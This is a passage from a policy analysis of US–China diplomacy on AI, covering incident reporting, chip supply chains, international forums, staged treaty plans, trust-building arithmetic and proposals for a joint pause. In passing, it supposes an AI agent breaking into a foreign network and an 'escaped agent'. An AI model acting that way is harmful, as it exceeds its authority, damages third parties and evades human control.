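The accord could still make a reporting rule easier to introduce. Once each company has a named safety team, the government knows whom to call, and an auditor could check whether the team passes on incidents in time. The task force could add such a rule. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to advise on how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has also commissioned a study of AI risk that covers "model control and accountability".

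A confidential US framework may already cover some incident reporting. The government set up the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models under the executive order of June 2026. It had not published the text by 9 September, when a group of advocates asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If the framework includes incident reports, secrecy makes it less useful for diplomacy, because Beijing cannot tell what Washington is likely to know.

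Chinese developers have firmer legal duties to report incidents than American ones. China required incident reports for general-purpose AI in 2025, and rules in force since that November give companies only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. These rules were written mainly for damage to a company's own systems, so it is less clear that a developer would have to report an agent that had broken into someone else's network abroad. Still, Beijing is more likely than Washington to have a legal right to the information. But it has no duty to pass any of it on, and Chinese officials may prefer to treat an embarrassing failure as a state secret.

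Neither country's reporting rules work well for open-weight models. The developer has no logs from the copies that other people run, so it may not learn of an incident before the victim does. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer networks. But if a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government would probably have no warning to give.

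The useful participants in such cases are the victims, cloud companies, and platforms such as Hugging Face, which can see who is distributing modified versions. The two governments could agree to pass on what these companies find, whichever country the model came from. The governments should not promise to report everything that models from their own countries do, because neither could keep that promise.

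### States that supply and host the chips

Limits on training would involve many more governments. American and Chinese developers make nearly all the strongest models, but the chips used to train them come from a supply chain that neither country controls alone.

| Stage | Leading companies | Government with most control |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
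| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking machines and chemicals | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States and Japan |
| Manufacture of the processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Specialized memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and United States |
| Strongest models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | United States |
| Strongest open-weight models | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba | China |

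Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. A survey by Epoch AI in early 2025 found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known large AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, with no third country close. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's total, and the shares have probably changed since.

The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2023, so their officials know how to license these sales and trace the buyers. They could use the same skills to enforce limits that applied to everyone. China would reasonably want proof that it was no longer their target, which might mean letting Chinese inspectors see where machines sold to American factories had gone.

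Taiwan is harder to include. A limit on AI training would depend on monitoring TSMC's factories, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. Taiwan already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to APEC as "Chinese Taipei". An AI agreement could use similar wording, or TSMC could accept monitoring under a contract. Neither would settle whether Chinese inspectors could enter a factory in Taiwan, and Taipei has strong reasons to refuse them entry.

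These suppliers will have less influence over China as it builds its own chip industry. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, and that they were ordering few of them while they developed their own. An agreement that worked only by withholding foreign parts would weaken each year, so China would have to accept monitors in its own factories.

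Countries that host large data centres matter because a developer barred from a training run at home could rent chips abroad. The Gulf states are the clearest example. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to a company in the United Arab Emirates, and the same number to one in Saudi Arabia. A training run on either shipment could reach the 2025 draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations within hours. Neither country leads in frontier models, but either could make a limit ineffective by ignoring it.

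Washington can put pressure on both because they want more chips. It has also brought many suppliers and hosts into Pax Silica, a group focused on AI supply chains that it announced in 2025 and began to expand in June 2026, according to The National (2026). Japan, South Korea and the Emirates have joined. The group could agree on a common register of chips fairly quickly. But it exists partly to reduce its members' dependence on China, so Beijing would hardly accept it as the body that enforces an agreement on both powers.

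### Russia, Europe and India

Russia has no frontier developer comparable to the leading American or Chinese ones, so an incident channel and a training limit could both begin without it. A nuclear commitment can achieve little without Russia, because Russia and the United States own close to nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026, so they have fewer regular meetings where they could raise AI. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin were due to hold a rare joint meeting during the November summit in Shenzhen, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). Asking Russia to match the Lima statement would be a modest request at such a meeting, because the statement requires no inspections.

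India and Pakistan should be next. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it publicly. Nobody died, and AI did not cause the launch, but the two countries have little time to judge whether a missile was fired deliberately. An agreement between them on AI and nuclear decisions would probably do more for them than signing an American and Chinese text. Israel, which does not acknowledge its nuclear weapons, and North Korea are much less likely to join.

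The European Union has more legal power over frontier AI companies than the size of its own AI industry would suggest. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable models on the European market must report serious incidents to the European Commission, which gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A voluntary code that most of the large American developers have signed sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Commission could therefore learn of a failure at an American company before the US government does. It could offer to share these reports, provided the companies' secrets were protected.

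Britain's main asset is its AI Security Institute, which tests leading American models. The experts in the National Committee's dialogue proposed inviting Britain, Canada and Singapore to discussions on extreme risks. Testers from one of these countries could run the same open-weight model through American and Chinese tests and explain why the results differed. Britain would struggle to look neutral in an argument about spying because it is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners, and Singapore would be more credible as a neutral party.

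### The United Nations and other forums

Several international forums already discuss AI. Most are open to more countries than the US–China talks, and most can do less.

| Forum | What it can do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Forty experts assess evidence on AI for all governments | Appointed in February over American objections |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Let every member state discuss civilian AI | First met in Geneva in July 2026, with a New York meeting due in 2027 |
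| AI summits that began at Bletchley | Bring leaders and companies together, issue declarations | 86 countries signed the New Delhi text in February |
| Summits on responsible military AI | Build common principles for armed forces | 35 of 85 countries endorsed the February text, without the US or China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Help developing countries gain access to AI and training | China's project, with no American support |
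| G20 | Bring most of the governments in this section to one table | An AI text about growth, and a leaders' summit in December |

The UN panel could be useful even though it cannot inspect anyone. If its experts agreed on what counts as loss of control, governments outside the US–China talks would have a definition that neither power had written alone. But the panel and the Global Dialogue deal only with civilian AI, so their work does not cover a false warning in a missile command.

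At the Dialogue's opening, the UN Secretary-General called for a global system to govern AI. Such a system is far away, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) indicates. American officials had announced "the rejection of global governance" at the New Delhi summit, in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States nevertheless signed the summit's declaration, as did China. Signing was easy because the text contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

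The summits on military AI have a more specific purpose, but they have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a text in Seoul in 2024. Far fewer endorsed one in Spain in February 2026, and the two strongest AI powers, the United States and China, did not. China has also not joined the American-led Political Declaration of 2023. Neither process is a promising place to settle what the November understanding between Trump and Xi means.

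In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The partnerships China formed there with 28 countries in July 2026 suggest real demand. Poorer countries have no AI laboratories to regulate, so they want access to models, chips and training more than they want rules for laboratories. The organization could give them a reason to join a later agreement on limits, but its checks on China's compliance would not be convincing because it is based in Shanghai.

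On membership alone, the G20 looks like the best size for talks about chips, since it includes the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the European Union, though not Taiwan. But the text its members produced in September, the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity, factories and economic growth. The United States holds the presidency this year and has been narrowing the group's agenda. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026), one delegate says the Americans saw the December summit as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi". A meeting between the two leaders may matter more for AI than the summit's joint declaration.

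### Two powers or many

The main reason to start with two states is speed. The 35 states at the Stockholm conference took far longer to agree on rules for military exercises than the United States and the Soviet Union took to agree on the hotline, although the Stockholm rules were also more demanding.

Two governments also need less common ground. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports Kyle Chan's argument that the countries with the most advanced systems can reduce shared risks without broad trust or strategic alignment. A leading Chinese foreign policy institute argued in a May essay that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead the rest of the world towards effective rules.

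EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. He has, however, agreed to a channel and a dialogue with Xi. A broad negotiation in 2027 that insisted on limits would probably have to begin without the United States, which has the strongest models.

Supporters of a broad start can argue that AI can harm countries outside the negotiations. The Medicare intrusion happened in Australia, which has no seat in the US–China talks, and an escaped agent or an engineered virus would not stay in the two countries that wrote the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues, according to a summary in AI Safety in China, that a handful of advanced countries should not write the rules among themselves and that developing countries need a say. Her argument suits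 China's diplomacy, but governments do rarely enforce rules enthusiastically when they had no part in writing them.

A bilateral forum is also fragile. If a dispute over Taiwan halted the talks, a wider group could keep comparing tests and grading incidents, and might pass on a message that neither Washington nor Beijing wanted to send directly. This is a good reason to involve Singapore or Britain early in technical work. It does less to justify adding dozens of governments to an emergency line, since each one would increase the risk of leaks and delays.

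The incident channel should include only the United States and China, provided that both governments publish their definitions and promise to warn victims in third countries. Other states could copy the format uninvited. Chip limits should be drafted with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, because their engineers know which machines and parts anyone can reliably count. If Washington and Beijing drafted the rules alone, they might find that the factories could not carry them out.

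## The years after: ways of getting from first steps to binding limits

Even a working incident channel would not lead to a binding limit by itself. People who have written about this step disagree over what has to come first: trust between the two governments, the technology to check compliance with a limit, a frightening event, or a larger American lead.

### Four orders of action

MacCarthy and Schonander would bring red lines or restrictions on releasing models into the talks only after regular contact between experts had restored "a minimum level of trust". They think it is too early to seek, as McGuire proposes, agreements that constrain Chinese AI somewhat and American AI modestly. They also say that the talks should not aim at a binding treaty, and that any wider forum that grows out of them should have no regulatory powers. A government that followed their advice would take sensible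 first steps but might never reach a limit. They do not explain how anyone would know that trust had reached the minimum.

Other plans would have governments talk now and develop verification tools at the same time. Scher and colleagues list measures that could start today: the United States and China would set up hotlines, and governments would track chips, fund trials of satellite monitoring, and develop devices that show whether a chip is training a model or running one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, also recommends a dedicated verification project as part of a plan for an American government programme to build human-level AI. The tools take years to develop, and a government can work on them before it trusts any other government. But China could see the work as hostile, because a device that reports a chip's location to help verify a treaty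 can also help the United States catch chips smuggled to China.

Scher and colleagues also want a complete treaty ready before leaders ask for one, so that governments can adopt it quickly once something alarms them. The nuclear test ban gives this idea some support, because negotiators had already worked on it for years when the Cuban missile crisis made leaders want a deal.

A finished treaty text would not be enough, though. In the team's timetable, authorities start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the day the treaty takes effect, those above 1,000 within ten days, and those above 100 within a hundred days. The smallest clusters take about two years. To meet this schedule, governments would already have to be monitoring the clusters above 1,000 chips. A crisis could also push leaders away from an agreement. If an AI-driven attack shut down a power grid, each government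 might suspect the other and speed up its own AI work.

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, would rather not wait for a crisis. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario, also called Plan A, that it recommends. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to a "verified slowdown" (the group's phrase, quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026), and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments track 98.5 per cent of AI chips. They let models grow quickly in the early 2030s, then pause at about the level of a human genius while researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

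If 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million frontier chips escaped tracking, about 300,000 would be missing, enough to exceed the 2025 draft treaty's ceiling in about an hour. That gap is presumably tolerable under Plan A because the declared sites would keep training much larger models, so a secret project would start well behind.

The remaining approach is to secure a lead and do without a binding deal. In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic argued that tighter export controls and action against distillation might give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company supports talks with Chinese experts on safety but thinks they will go best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It also expects a large lead to ease the pressure to skimp on testing. Anthropic would profit from a policy that held back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its argument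 carefully.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the lead should be in, how long it would have to last, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The last question is the most awkward for Anthropic's plan. A government that is far behind has good reason to steal models, or to refuse any limit that would keep it behind permanently. The Soviet Union agreed to cap its missile launchers in 1972, after overtaking the United States in land-based missiles.

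Much of this disagreement depends on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be about enough for that, if the leader was willing to use all of it. But in a later essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he estimated that the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that many years of slower progress are necessary. If he is right, no plausible lead is long enough, and the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

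### The stages in the 2025 draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who propose a treaty, sketch how two governments that begin with small steps could reach it. The first four of the sketch's six stages lead up to the treaty. In the last two, the world uses the time gained to solve the safety problems and then builds superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, and give no conditions for moving from one stage to the next. The last column of the table lists some possible conditions.

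| Stage | What the United States and China would do | Possible condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency | Rule out some uses of AI, promise not to be first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks, start tracking chips and studying verification | Each government knows where the large clusters on its own territory are |
| 2. Closer communication | Link senior AI and cyber officials, exchange confidential yearly accounts of important AI systems, give notice of very large training runs | For a year, the notices match what intelligence agencies can see |
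| 3. Commitments and trials | Negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used | The checks catch planted violations without exposing secrets |
| 4. Treaty | Put the limits, chip monitoring and research restrictions into force | Developers can show that they know how to build superintelligence safely |

The two governments have not followed this order so far. The incident channel resembles the links in stage two, but the governments have not made stage one's harder promise about cyberattacks.

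The yearly accounts in stage two would leave out model weights and algorithms but include the location and capacity of data centres, so this stage requires more trust than its place in the sequence suggests.

The largest jump is from stage two to stage three. Until then, developers in both countries can train whatever they like. In stage three their governments start negotiating a ban on the largest training runs. Notices and hotlines may make such a ban easier to check, but they give neither government a reason to want one. That reason would have to come from fear of the technology, and the sketch does not explain how both governments would come to fear it at about the same time.

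### How much a kept promise proves

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out a theory of building trust in stages in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He proposed that one side in the Cold War should announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the other to respond. If the other side did, the next concession could be larger. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled such steps mathematically in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his account, a concession is reassuring if a government that planned to exploit its rival would have been reluctant to make it.

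Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is sincere about limiting dangerous AI. A sincere government would honour every step, while an insincere one would honour half of them to keep up appearances. Out of 100 such governments, all 50 sincere ones and 25 of the 50 insincere ones would honour the first step. If Beijing honours it, Washington should raise its estimate to 50 out of 75, or 67 per cent. After a second honoured step, the estimate should rise to 50 out of 62.5, or 80 per cent.

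If the step requires so little sacrifice that an insincere government would honour it 95 per cent of the time, Washington's belief that the other government is sincere rises only to 51 per cent (50 out of 97.5), and reaching 80 per cent would take about 27 such steps. A single step that an insincere government would honour only 10 per cent of the time would raise the belief to 91 per cent.

Governments give up little by joining a phone line, answering a test message or affirming human control of nuclear weapons. These steps may prevent accidents, but they are weak evidence that a government would keep to a limit on AI. A government would provide better evidence by admitting an embarrassing incident before its rival found out, giving notice of a training run it could have hidden, or letting inspectors into a data centre.

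How much trust a limit requires depends on how much a government would lose if the other side cheated. Suppose Washington gains 10 from a deal if Beijing keeps it and loses 30 if Beijing cheats. Washington should then accept only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of Beijing, the point at which the expected gain (0.75 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 30). Two of the moderately costly steps would be enough. But if inspections caught cheating early and cut the loss to 5, Washington would need to be only 33 per cent sure, and it was surer than that at the start. Better checks reduce the trust governments have to build, which is a strong argument for developing verification alongside the talks.

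These calculations treat each step as an independent test. But a long record of small successes can mislead, because an insincere government might honour every small step so that it could cheat when more was at stake. Sincere governments also fail sometimes. If a sincere government answered 80 per cent of urgent calls and an insincere one 50 per cent, a single unanswered call would cut Washington's confidence in Beijing's sincerity from 50 to 29 per cent. The Chinese foreign ministry's slow reply in 2001, for example, is weak evidence about its sincerity. Washington would need to learn how Beijing's offices normally respond before drawing conclusions from a silence.

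Beijing has to make the same calculation about Washington, and to allow for a change of president.

### The pace of talks and the pace of AI

Building trust takes time, and AI may be developing faster than before. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

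The earlier pace is that of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's estimate of about two times that pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. The table shows how much progress, measured at the earlier pace, each figure implies during negotiations as long as some from the Cold War.

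| Length of talks | At 1.1 times | At 1.4 times | At 2 times | At 2.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months, as for small measures | 9 months | 11 months | 16 months | 23 months |
| 2.5 years, as for SALT I | 2.8 years | 3.5 years | 5 years | 7.3 years |
| 9 years, as for START I | 10 years | 13 years | 18 years | 26 years |

The incident channel still had no announced staff in early December, almost seven months after the Beijing summit in May. At twice the earlier pace, that was enough time for more than a year's worth of AI progress.

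The table assumes that the speed stays constant, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers at a single company, and a model can improve on such tasks without becoming more dangerous to the same degree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Diplomats will face the same difficulty, since the data that would best convince Beijing that a limit is urgent might also help Chinese companies catch up.

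Even if the lower estimates are right, governments have reason to start work on verification before they trust each other. The summary of Plan A says the necessary technology would take one to two years to develop. If work began in January 2027, it would finish between early 2028 and early 2029, one to two years before superintelligence would otherwise arrive in the group's scenario. If governments first spent two years building trust, the technology would not be ready until 2030 or 2031. Someone who expects superintelligence decades from now would lose much less by waiting.

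Fast progress also makes fixed numbers a poor basis for a treaty, so negotiators would need to agree early on how to revise a compute threshold. Domestic lawmaking is slow too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive worries that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the years it can take Congress to act.

### Slowing down alone

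One side could also slow down first and hope its rival takes this as a sign of good faith. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The test ban treaty followed within two months. Moscow could check from a distance that he was keeping his word.

The nearest AI example is Anthropic's recent decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

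Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, while Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. On these figures, a country that leads by 6 to 12 months would lose around 1 per cent of its lead, compared with 12 to 23 per cent if it lost the full six weeks.

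The delay is also weak evidence of sincerity by Kydd's standard. A company that cared only about winning might well spend six weeks protecting its weights, because a thief could wipe out its lead. Beijing cannot easily confirm that training has stopped. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, who could vouch for a delay, access similar to that of employees, but Chinese officials may not believe American evaluators. One company's delay also does not bind its competitors or its government.

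The essay announcing it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), does not read like an invitation to China either. Amodei supports coordination with Beijing on safety but insists on export controls and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The delay may well make Anthropic's next model safer, but it was not designed to reassure Beijing and probably won't.

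A waiting period would slow progress more. Amodei proposes a law under which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects delays of about two weeks for the first milestone and four weeks for the second. A rival would have trouble verifying compliance from outside, because it would need to know how a company uses its unreleased models.

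Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, going as slowly as they could without falling behind. A pause would be much more convincing than a six-week delay, because few governments would sacrifice so much just for show. But a 90-day pause would use up a quarter to a half of a lead of 6 to 12 months, and Washington would have to see some response from Beijing well before the rest was gone. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

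### Trading chips for safety

Washington could also make China an offer, most obviously of advanced chips, since China used the Geneva talks to protest against American controls on them. Chhabra (2025), who had helped lead the American delegation there and later joined Anthropic, told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools were "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He was arguing against selling them, but his point also explains why Beijing would be interested. Because the sale would put the American lead at risk, it might also persuade Chinese officials that American safety proposals were not just a way to hold China back.

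Singer, at Carnegie, says Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, and that a grand bargain to ease AI competition is "neither realistic nor desirable". The practical case against a trade is strong, because the buyer would have chips that work for years but could abandon its safety promise the day after delivery, perhaps without anyone noticing. More chips in China would also give inspectors more to monitor if the two countries later agreed on a limit.

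Payment may not be necessary, because China has its own reasons to fear extreme risks. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for these risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder described as similar to his own company's. If Washington paid for precautions that Beijing would have taken anyway, Beijing would have a reason to delay further precautions until it received another offer. But self-interest has not yet led Chinese companies to do much. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations by 2025.

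Supporters of a trade can argue that Washington should sell while China still needs American chips. But Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If that is right, American leverage is growing and there is no hurry to use it. Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, though, which suggests that they, or their government, may value the chips less than Washington assumes.

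Renting chips to Chinese companies would be safer than selling them. Washington could let the companies use chips in a monitored data centre in a third country, and cut them off if Beijing broke the agreement. But in November the Commerce Department restricted chip exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Companies will also need licences to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

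The rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026), the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. That is some evidence that the governments can keep chip controls separate from cooperation on AI safety, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. It is too early to be sure, because the governments have announced no separate round of AI talks since, and analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test a fragile détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

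AsiaOne reported in October that China had proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. If these took effect, each government would have restrictions it could relax. They could start by exempting safety tests, incident data and verification equipment, which would give neither country more computing power. Without such exemptions, an engineer might need an export licence to explain to a foreign counterpart how a monitoring device works.

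### A sequence for one government

Washington could combine parts of these plans. It would prepare at home and work on verification from the start, make each new commitment to Beijing depend on how the last one went, and keep a draft treaty ready in case a crisis created the political will for one. The dates and pass marks below are illustrative, and several steps overlap.

| Step and start date | What must be ready | Test for moving on | Grounds for stopping |
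|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare at home, January 2027 | Incident reporting rules for developers, money for verification research, a draft treaty | In a drill, a company's warning reaches the White House within an hour | None, since this is useful whatever Beijing does |
| Run the incident channel, spring 2027 | Duty officers and a list of events to report | Beijing answers nine out of ten surprise test messages within an hour for six months | Repeated notices that Beijing knew were false |
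| Exchange notice of very large training runs, late 2027 | A compute threshold and a duty on developers to declare their plans | For a year, notices match the evidence from satellites and chip sales | A large run that Beijing deliberately hid |
| Try out verification at one data centre in each country, early 2028 | Devices that American experts have already tried to fool, and legal permission for inspectors to enter | The devices catch 95 per cent of planted violations and neither host finds a leak | Inspectors collecting information outside their remit |
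| Pause the largest training runs together for 90 days, late 2028 | A register of most large clusters in both countries, and a plan for resuming | Neither side finds a large run it cannot explain | Strong evidence of cheating, or a third country about to overtake both |
| Put a binding limit into force, 2029 or later | Agreement from the states that supply chips, Senate approval, a way to revise thresholds | Regular reviews of whether the limit is still necessary | Serious violations, or proof that developers can safely go further |

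The one-hour target for the home drill has a precedent. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system that the United States set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI warning would take longer if it had to start inside a company, so the drill should begin there. She also recommends writing plans in advance for situations such as the theft of a model's weights or a rival's development of human-level AI, which Washington could do without taking over the industry.

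The joint pause comes before the treaty because it limits what either side can lose. If Beijing cheated, it would gain at most 90 days. Both governments would also learn whether their checks worked on real training runs. Each would give up much more by pausing than by answering a phone, so keeping to the pause would be better evidence of sincerity.

A serious AI accident could justify going straight to the pause, even with poor checks. The draft treaty would then save months of work, but only if officials had been registering chips since 2027.

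Export controls could stay in place through the first four steps. At the joint pause, Washington could offer to rent China computing power at monitored sites, because by then it would have tested a way to see how the chips were used. If Beijing refused to go that far without an earlier concession, Washington could make the offer sooner, on a small scale and with chips it could switch off.

Failure at one step should not end all the others. If Beijing hid a training run, Washington would have good reason to stop exchanging notices and call off the pause. But it should keep the incident channel open, since a government that trains powerful models in secret may also have accidents that others need to hear about. If the talks had produced no verified notices by the end of 2028, Washington would have to choose between Lifland's fallback, moving as slowly as the competition allowed, and Anthropic's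 preferred course, building a larger lead. The incident rules and verification research would be useful in either case.
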